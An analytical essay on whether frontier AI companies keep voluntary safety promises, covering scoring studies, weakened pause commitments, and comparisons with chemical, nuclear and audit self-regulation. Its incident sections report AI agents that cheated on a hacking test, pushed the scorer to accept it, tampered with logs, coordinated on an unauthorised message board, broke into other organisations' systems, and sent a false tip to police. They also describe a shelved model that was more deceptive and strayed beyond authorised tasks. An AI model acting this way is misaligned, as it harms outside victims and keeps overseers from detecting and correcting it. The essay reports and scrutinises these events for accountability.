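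The number of companies with a safety framework is becoming less informative as a test of voluntary promises. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to have one, so a new framework may show only that a company obeys the law. Some companies without a framework never promised one. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, did not sign the Seoul commitments. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that both were among 17 Chinese companies that promised in December 2024 to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards.

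### Sixteen companies and thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues looked only at what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, not at leaks, press reports or outside analyses. A company scored one on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, but the companies that signed in September 2023, 15 months before it, averaged only 45%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is good practice but also promotes the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens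 understand AI.

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 76%. With yes-or-no scores split this evenly, two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the agreement is only moderate. The team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments, since people can reasonably differ on what it takes to "advance privacy". A difference of a few points between two companies therefore means little, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large to be explained by differences in interpretation.

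The most striking score is the 17% for protecting model weights. The three indicators ask whether a company stores the weights securely, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Three indicators for 16 companies make 48 judgements. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two points each, and Amazon and Google one each, which makes eight points in total:

8 ÷ 48 = 16.7%

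The other 11 companies earned nothing. However, the paper's detailed tables show a score of 23%, or 11 points out of 48, which includes all three points for Palantir by default because it does not develop frontier models. Leaving Palantir out gives 8 out of 45, or 18%, which is probably the fairest figure.

These zeros are weak evidence that companies leave their weights unprotected. Publishing security arrangements can help attackers, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. Anthropic did not get the point for limiting access because its policy described tools for managing access but did not specifically mention access to weights. That omission is very little evidence of who at Anthropic can copy the files. But each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so companies can evidently disclose something about their security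 without compromising it.

The scoring was sometimes generous too. Watermarking scored 92% largely because the researchers gave full marks to companies whose models make no audio or images. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. Half of Palantir's 14 points came by default. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% average therefore contains errors in both directions, and it is hard to tell which are larger.

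It is even harder to tell what difference the promises made. Wang and colleagues searched for actions dating back to the start of 2023, at least six months before any company signed. Companies may therefore have earned some points for things they were already doing or would have done anyway. A better test would compare each company before and after it signed, or compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign. Wang and colleagues suggest a simpler approach in which companies report, six months after making a promise, what they have done about it and whether they would have done it anyway.

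Several companies have given their own accounts of how they kept their commitments, and some claim more than Wang and colleagues would allow. Meta counted its published documentation as information sharing, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing something beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited a scheme that rewards people for finding security flaws but did not specify that it covered AI systems. Anthropic has a web page that lists what it has done on each of its commitments, an approach Wang and colleagues recommended to other companies. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories about their progress, and six replied. Wang and colleagues describe the results as similar to their own, with more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of information sharing.

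### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

A company can publish a safety framework, as it promised in Seoul, without committing to much. Stelling and colleagues, who work at or with the non-profit SaferAI, read the 12 published frameworks to find out what they would oblige the companies to do. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, grouped under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. A phrase such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will".

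Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low partly because the standard is very demanding. The researchers adapted it from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, and describe it as aspirational. A score of 34% therefore does not mean that Anthropic has kept a third of its promises.

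The paper's most useful figure is probably its "peer ceiling", which combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion into a score for an imaginary company that had copied every rival's best practice. That company scores 54%. To see how the calculation works, suppose there were only two criteria, and one company scored 75% on the first and nothing on the second, while another did the reverse. Both would average 37.5%, but a company that copied the better half of each framework would score 75%.

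The imaginary company's score is three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic's, so companies could improve considerably without inventing anything. A company that calls a commitment impractical has to explain why a competitor has already made it. But the imaginary company would still miss nearly half the available marks, because on many criteria even the best framework is weak. No company had a convincing process for discovering kinds of risk it had not already thought of, and all 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

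| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is responsible | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

Banks and airlines already assign responsibility for risk, so AI companies know how it can be done. Yet only Anthropic described a position like a chief risk officer in detail, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Immature science is a weaker excuse for these omissions than for poor risk analysis.

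The peer ceiling shows that companies can write such commitments, which is easier than carrying them out. Stelling and colleagues did not examine what companies do in practice, but they note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document much like a system card, although xAI had promised in its framework to share test results. Scoring only the frameworks can also understate what a company does. Anthropic had described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but got no credit for it because its framework did not include the practice, and the researchers could not tell whether it had continued.

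SaferAI also had some stake in the results. It helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, and one of its researchers helped develop the scheme it used to score companies. SaferAI disclosed both facts and published a quotation and an explanation for each of its 780 scores, so readers can check whether it favoured G42. The scores are also partly out of date, because they cover a May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

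### Grades from seven reviewers

The Future of Life Institute looked beyond frameworks to what companies do. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including dangerous-capability tests, whistleblower protection and harm the companies' products had already caused. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies on an American school scale. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

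Anthropic got the top grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each a D-. The reviewers failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Every company got its lowest or joint-lowest grade for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and the best grade in that category was a D+. The reviewers also criticised the leading companies for weakening their promises to pause.

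The institute also surveyed the nine companies. Only five replied, and a company could lose marks simply for not answering. The replies included some information that was not in public documents. OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. It also indicated that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

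The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), covered eight companies, not including Mistral, and used 35 indicators. The new edition added two indicators to the current-harms area, on major safety incidents and military use, so the grades in that area, and therefore the overall grades, are hard to compare between editions. The other five areas kept their indicators, and the table shows how five companies' grades changed in those areas.

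| Company | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Control of advanced AI | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B to C+ | C+ to B- | D to D+ | B- to B | A- to B+ |
| OpenAI | B to C+ | C+ to C+ | D to D+ | C+ to C | B to B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ to C+ | C+ to C | D to D | C- to C- | C to B- |
| Meta | D to D+ | D+ to C- | F to F | D to D+ | D- to D+ |
| xAI | D to D- | D+ to D | F to F | D to F | C to D |

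Nine of these 25 grades rose and ten fell, so there is no general trend. Meta improved and xAI declined, though xAI also did not return the survey, for the first time since the first edition. Many of the changes are a single step, which one new reviewer on a small panel could cause. OpenAI's overall grade, for example, fell from a C+ to a C because its score went from 2.31 to 2.28.

The reviewers may share a viewpoint. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that panel members have significant concerns about advanced AI. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded the advocacy group Encode. Two of the 37 indicators also come close to measuring a company's cooperation with the institute. One is whether the company completed the institute's survey, and the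 other is whether it endorsed a statement, listed among the institute's own projects, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

A panel less worried about AI would probably have given higher grades, but it might still have ranked the companies in the same order, because general worry about AI does not explain why Anthropic got a C+ and xAI an F. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the grades.

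Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models like its own. It argued that customers can add the safety controls they need and that outsiders can examine the models. Mistral has a point about some criteria. One indicator is whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards by training a model further, which is very hard once users have the weights. But a company with open models can still publish a whistleblower protection policy and the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

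### What companies disclose in general

Mistral also did badly in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about building their models, the models themselves and how people use them. Developers of open models tended to disclose more than others, but Mistral, which is one of them, scored 37 points lower than in 2024, a drop of more than two-thirds.

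The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use their models and how that use affects the economy. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results for, although such overlap can inflate those results.

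The fall in the average score overstates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the researchers added new indicators and made several others stricter. The 2025 index also covered different companies, including some secretive ones not scored before. Still, some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it remained one of the most transparent developers.

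Nondisclosure also distorts this index less than the others, because disclosure is what it measures. Wan and colleagues give a company zero for not disclosing its training data, for example. But nobody can infer from a transparency score, even IBM's 95, whether a company's models are safe or dangerous.

### Which companies score well

The four projects used very different standards, so the percentages in the next table are comparable only within a column.

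| Company | White House promises, to end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | Overall safety grade, mid-2026 | Transparency, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C | Middle group |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ | Middle group |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C | Middle group |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded | Not scored |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded | Middle group |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ | Middle group |
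| IBM | 53% | Not scored | Not graded | Top group |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F | Bottom group |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F | Bottom group |

OpenAI and Anthropic take the first two places in each of the first three columns. This agreement lends the rankings some support, but less than it would if the projects were independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence in its section on safety frameworks, though its own reviewers did the grading. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index. All the projects also relied mostly on documents that companies chose to publish, which gave companies with large policy teams an advantage.

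The first six companies in the table belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, when Wang and colleagues scored them. These six averaged 74% on the White House promises, and the other ten signatories averaged 41%. Membership might improve a company's behaviour, since the forum has published technical reports partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. But the commitments also suit frontier developers better than companies like Salesforce, to which some of the commitments barely apply. Companies also earned credit on two of the 30 indicators largely for belonging to the forum, which could explain up to seven of the roughly 33 points between the groups.

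Early signatories also scored higher. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. However, this finding is nearly the same as the one about forum members, because six of the seven early signatories belong to the forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the later signatories' average. One company is weak evidence, but its score gives no sign that signing early helped a company outside the forum.

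Forum members were not unusually open. The five in the transparency index all scored in the middle, far below IBM, which had scored only 53% on the White House promises. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a very good one. If so, published rankings may get the worst companies to disclose more without getting the best to disclose much.

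The scores show that AI companies have not publicly demonstrated that they keep their promises, and that the largest American developers come closest to doing so. This is a failure of self-regulation even if every company has kept its promises, because one stated aim of the White House commitments was to earn public trust. None of these researchers could inspect the companies' records, which would be necessary to determine how much of the shortfall is due to broken promises and how much to missing documentation.

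## What AI companies did when their promises became costly

A company's actions when a promise becomes hard to keep are better evidence of its commitment than a score based on its published documents. Watermarking images takes a developer little effort, but a developer that stops training a model loses time while its rivals carry on. In 2025 and 2026, several companies had to decide whether to pause, whether to release a model that had done badly in tests, and whether to admit that their models had broken into other people's systems.

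### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise that it would stop training a model if the necessary safeguards were not ready. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections against misuse and theft at each level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described what the company would do if a model in training turned out to need third-level security that was not yet in place: "We will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard."

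A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The original 2023 policy had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis from the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic had therefore loosened the condition well before it needed the exception.

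Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general promise to pause. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in two situations, but only for models that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers:

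- Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- All its competitors at that level can make such an argument, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs.

Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, even though Anthropic gives that situation as its reason for the change. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. It wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Its remaining promises to delay therefore apply mainly where delay would put it at the least disadvantage.

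Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. The US government had turned against regulation. Some of the protections that future models might need were more than any single company could provide. The research organisation RAND had described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

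These are serious reasons, but Anthropic had also changed its rules at convenient moments. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its third-level safeguards, it excluded more kinds of disloyal employee from the threats its security standard had to cover, arguing that too few insiders could steal a model to affect the risk much. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models could replace an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, its new policy removed both the threshold and the obligation. Anthropic was not simply avoiding the work, since it published a report on sabotage risk even though it had judged its latest model to be below the threshold.

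Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better to admit this than to retain a promise it would not honour. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Version 3.0 kept the existing protections and added regular risk reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use. But Williams and Freund worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the added transparency. They also thought Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believed companies could not solve the problem alone.

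Anthropic's policy allowed revisions, so the company did not break it by changing it, and it published the new text and its reasons. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers nevertheless considered the commitment broken. Williams and Freund blame Anthropic for letting people believe that the promise was more binding than it was. If a company can withdraw a promise just before keeping it becomes burdensome, people relying on that promise are little better off than if the company had broken it.

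Later revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April 2026 Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults on policy, request external reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped giving the fully unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. In the July text, version 3.4, Anthropic also says it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations that its formal promises do not cover. This may be sincere, but nobody could show that Anthropic had failed to consider a pause.

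### Changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Under its original *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, OpenAI rated the risk that remained after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. It would release a model only if that risk was medium or below, and develop it further only if the risk was high or below.

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped using the low and medium ratings, leaving only High and Critical for dangerous capabilities. It may release a High model once the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards meet that standard, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. It also requires sufficient safeguards while such a model is being developed.

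The new version added a clause allowing OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, although its conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote. OpenAI also weakened its commitment to outside review, a less conspicuous change that may matter as much. In 2023 it promised that independent third parties would audit its risk ratings, but in 2025 it promised outside evaluation only when it thought a release warranted this and "when available and feasible".

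| | Earlier promise | Later promise | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025: pause training until the required security is in place | 2026: delay the most capable models if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all its rivals at that level have contained the risk | No promise to delay |
| OpenAI | 2023: release at medium risk or below; continue development at high risk or below | 2025: release High models with sufficient safeguards; halt development of Critical models until standards exist | May relax its safeguards, but must stay more protective than the rival |

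The evidence on Google DeepMind and Meta is thinner. The Future of Life Institute listed both, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, as having "weakened or voided" pledges to pause, but its summary does not give their old and new wording or a reason for Meta's change. The institute urged Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" and found it unclear which body inside the company could stop a release without the executives' consent. Semafor reported that Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, has suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

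The institute's reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts and undermining safety frameworks "across the board". One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies were now planning to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. His description is harsh but roughly fits Anthropic's position in a close race. It fits OpenAI's text less well, because OpenAI still promises to halt at Critical.

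### A possible Critical model

OpenAI had to apply that promise sixteen months after writing it. On 18 August 2026, it announced that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

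OpenAI later said that after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused "certain frontier training" for two weeks, including some of GPT-6 Astra's. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen its alignment training. It also introduced an alignment test that can block even its own staff from using a model. By 8 September it had released Astra.

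OpenAI may have kept its promise by stopping work until it had better safeguards, or it may have stopped only the work that was easiest to stop while rewriting the rule it was supposed to follow. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what training continued during those two weeks and what standard OpenAI applied when it resumed the rest.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had insisted only days before the August announcement that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. So the company that paused was OpenAI, which still had a promise to halt in its framework. But OpenAI had also just had a large and embarrassing incident, which probably explains the pause better than the framework's wording does. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so each had financial reasons both to release models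 quickly and to avoid a scandal.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest case of restraint came a month later, on 28 September, when Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

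OpenAI's case is good evidence that an internal test can stop a product. The company had a release planned, faced strong competition, and admitted that its newer model was in some ways worse. In November, it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

However, outside researchers could not test a model that OpenAI had not released. The public knows about the failed tests from the company and from newspaper reporting, and cannot tell how badly the model failed or whether earlier models would have passed. It is also unclear how much OpenAI gave up by holding the model back. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it seems to have gone without a new flagship model for only weeks. Customers also do not want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have held the model back for commercial reasons alone.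 Withholding a dangerous model that would have sold well would have been a stronger test of its promises.

### Models that acted on real systems

Disclosing an incident also exposes a company to lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity. In the summer and autumn of 2026, four developers reported or confirmed that models being tested had acted on real systems belonging to other people.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it, and when | When the public learned of it |
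|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 7–13 July | Hugging Face and, by its own account, OpenAI; July | July, with detailed reports on 26 August |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | Months before July | Anthropic, searching its records after OpenAI's announcement; July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's models enter a fourth organisation's systems | Before Anthropic's August search | Anthropic, gathering records for METR; August | By 9 September |
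| A Meta model enters a company's systems | By early August | Unclear | Early August |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | By September | Unclear | September |
| An Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic; about two months later | 9 October |

The Meta and Google cases come from CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*.

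The delays differ because Hugging Face's security team noticed something suspicious while the problem with OpenAI's agents was still recent, whereas nobody noticed Anthropic's first three cases when they happened, according to Freedman and Hadfield's *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026). Anthropic found them only because a rival's announcement prompted it to look.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the site's operators marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. It called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's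 Claude AI submits a false tip...* that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". A false lead in a murder case could waste detectives' time or put an innocent person under suspicion, and the police could not guard against that without knowing the tip came from an AI.

### What outside investigators found at OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack is the best documented of these incidents because OpenAI let outsiders investigate it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company asked the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its main findings. OpenAI also worked with METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to assess how the models had behaved.

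Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. They found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). People had previously believed that one or two agents had carried out the attack.

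The agents were trying to cheat on a test of hacking skills. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had found a way to cheat within four hours. They then spent days working together to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. Companies such as Anthropic have found incidents by searching their records, so an agent that could alter those records might hide an incident from its developer as well as from the public.

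OpenAI wrote that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it had never intended to release, so a check timed to product launches would have missed it.

The investigation was only partly independent. The investigators reached their own conclusions, which made the incident look much bigger. But OpenAI had invited them, and it defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a wider scope, starting on 26 June, so the investigators did examine some of what came before. OpenAI could also redact the report, though METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things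 after both reports appeared.

### Does disclosure show that self-regulation works?

Supporters of self-regulation can point to Anthropic. It disclosed its first three break-ins even though no outsider seems to have known about them and it could probably have kept quiet. It then kept looking and reported a fourth. It also called its models' behaviour misaligned when it could have blamed everything on a faulty test set-up. OpenAI's disclosure seems to have encouraged Anthropic's, which is how a good industry norm might spread.

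The OpenAI case is weaker evidence of candour. Hugging Face had noticed the attack and could have announced it, so OpenAI had less to gain from silence. OpenAI does deserve credit for letting investigators show that the incident was far larger than people had thought.

Freedman and Hadfield, who support the licensed evaluators proposed in the FRONTIER Act, draw the opposite conclusion from the same events. They argue that no independent institution would have discovered the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, confirmed what happened or required the companies to disclose them. California's SB 53 does require developers to report some incidents, but the reports go to the state rather than the public, and developers cannot report incidents they have not noticed.

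The known cases suggest that detection was a bigger problem than dishonesty. Anthropic was open about its break-ins once it found them, but that took months. A promise to disclose would not have helped the affected organisations during that time, but better monitoring by the company or an outside body might have.

Even this conclusion depends on the cases that became public. A company that found an incident and hid it would not appear in the table. Working out how often companies disclose incidents would require knowing how many happened and how many the companies noticed. Three imaginary industries that each disclose 18 incidents a year illustrate the problem.

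| Industry | Incidents | Noticed by companies | Disclosed | Share of noticed incidents disclosed | Share of all incidents disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchful and candid | 20 | 20 | 18 | 90% | 90% |
| Careless but candid | 100 | 20 | 18 | 90% | 18% |
| Watchful but secretive | 100 | 90 | 18 | 20% | 18% |

The public would read the same 18 announcements in either case, so it could not tell whether to demand better detection, as in the careless industry, or a legal duty to disclose, as in the secretive one. A rise in announcements would not settle this either, because models could be behaving worse or companies could be looking harder.

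The incidents that made headlines are not the only ones. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of cases across the major companies in which agents clearly acted against the intentions of their developers or users. After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that companies log such cases systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including what had motivated the agents. Consistent logs would supply some of the missing numbers. But a secretive company could also leave incidents out of its log, so someone outside the company would need to be able to check the log against the underlying records.

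## Evidence from other industries

Outsiders cannot yet check AI companies' logs against the underlying records, but some older industries are easier to check. American chemical plants must report what they release, an inspector can sample the smoke from an Indian textile mill, and investigators can examine the wreckage of an aircraft. These industries therefore offer better evidence than AI does on whether companies follow rules they write themselves and whether it matters who pays the auditor.

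### Promises without penalties: the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. The industry's main American trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel a persistent offender but had not done so by the late 1990s.

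King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other companies. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using emissions figures that plants had to report by law. They counted 246 chemicals and gave the more toxic ones more weight. Because a large, careful plant could otherwise have looked worse than a small, careless one, they scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal for its size and type.

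The companies that joined were already dirtier than comparable companies that did not. After the programme started, non-members' yearly emissions cuts grew by about 11 percentage points, while members' cuts grew by only about 2. In the main comparison, members also improved more slowly relative to similar plants, but when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, that difference could have been due to chance. It is therefore safer to conclude that joining did not help than that it did harm.

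King and Lenox suspected that some companies joined to hide poor performance, because membership made it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones. But members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison. The programme also had other aims, such as preventing accidents, that the study did not measure.

AI safety frameworks resemble the Responsible Care codes in that each company sets its own thresholds. Like Responsible Care, the White House accord has no penalties, but it does require an external auditor, which Responsible Care lacked in the years King and Lenox studied. AI has no equivalent of the emissions figures, so there is currently no similar way to show whether the companies that signed the accord are any safer than those that did not.

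The chemical industry tightened its Responsible Care programme. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report had said his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care. Public data allowed King and Lenox to embarrass the industry into reform, though it took more than a decade.

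### Self-regulation that people admire: nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December, the utilities that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees judged INPO a surprising success. The utilities were hostages of each other because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

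The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) describes how INPO sent about 20 inspectors to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Some were permanent staff and others were on loan from utilities. Those who joined for a single inspection could not work for the utility being inspected. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including preparation and writing.

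INPO graded every site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no site had received that grade since the late 1980s.

More than embarrassment was at stake:

- The utilities' mutual insurer could see the grades and charged safer plants less. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight.
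- INPO told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, about serious problems at particular plants. According to King and Lenox, it twice revealed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

INPO gained this influence slowly. According to a presentation published by the think tank CSIS, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and it gained more authority after a review by senior executives. From 1984 its inspectors reported pervasive problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on duty. INPO did not help force out the utility's leaders until 1988, after the plant had shut down.

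The evidence that INPO made plants safer is weaker than INPO's reputation suggests. Every US nuclear utility belongs to it, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, and the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout. The country has had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979, but such accidents would be rare anyway. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 MIT research that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns.

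Like the nuclear industry, frontier AI has few companies, and a scandal at one can damage the others. INPO matches industry salaries, and an AI inspectorate would benefit from doing the same. But King and Lenox point out that regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities. A utility could show its methods to inspectors from another region with little risk of losing customers, whereas an AI developer would be showing its research to a direct rival. AI developers in the United States also have no mutual insurer like the utilities', and no regulator that can shut them down as the NRC can shut down a reactor.

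Camacho reported that by April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and defended plans for fewer public inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. But NRC oversight is one of the reasons INPO works, so reducing it may make INPO less effective.

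### Who pays the auditor: factories in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting factories to undergo yearly audits. Each factory chose and paid an auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile mill cost roughly 40,000. An auditor who did all the work for the average fee would have lost money, and many apparently skipped some measurements.

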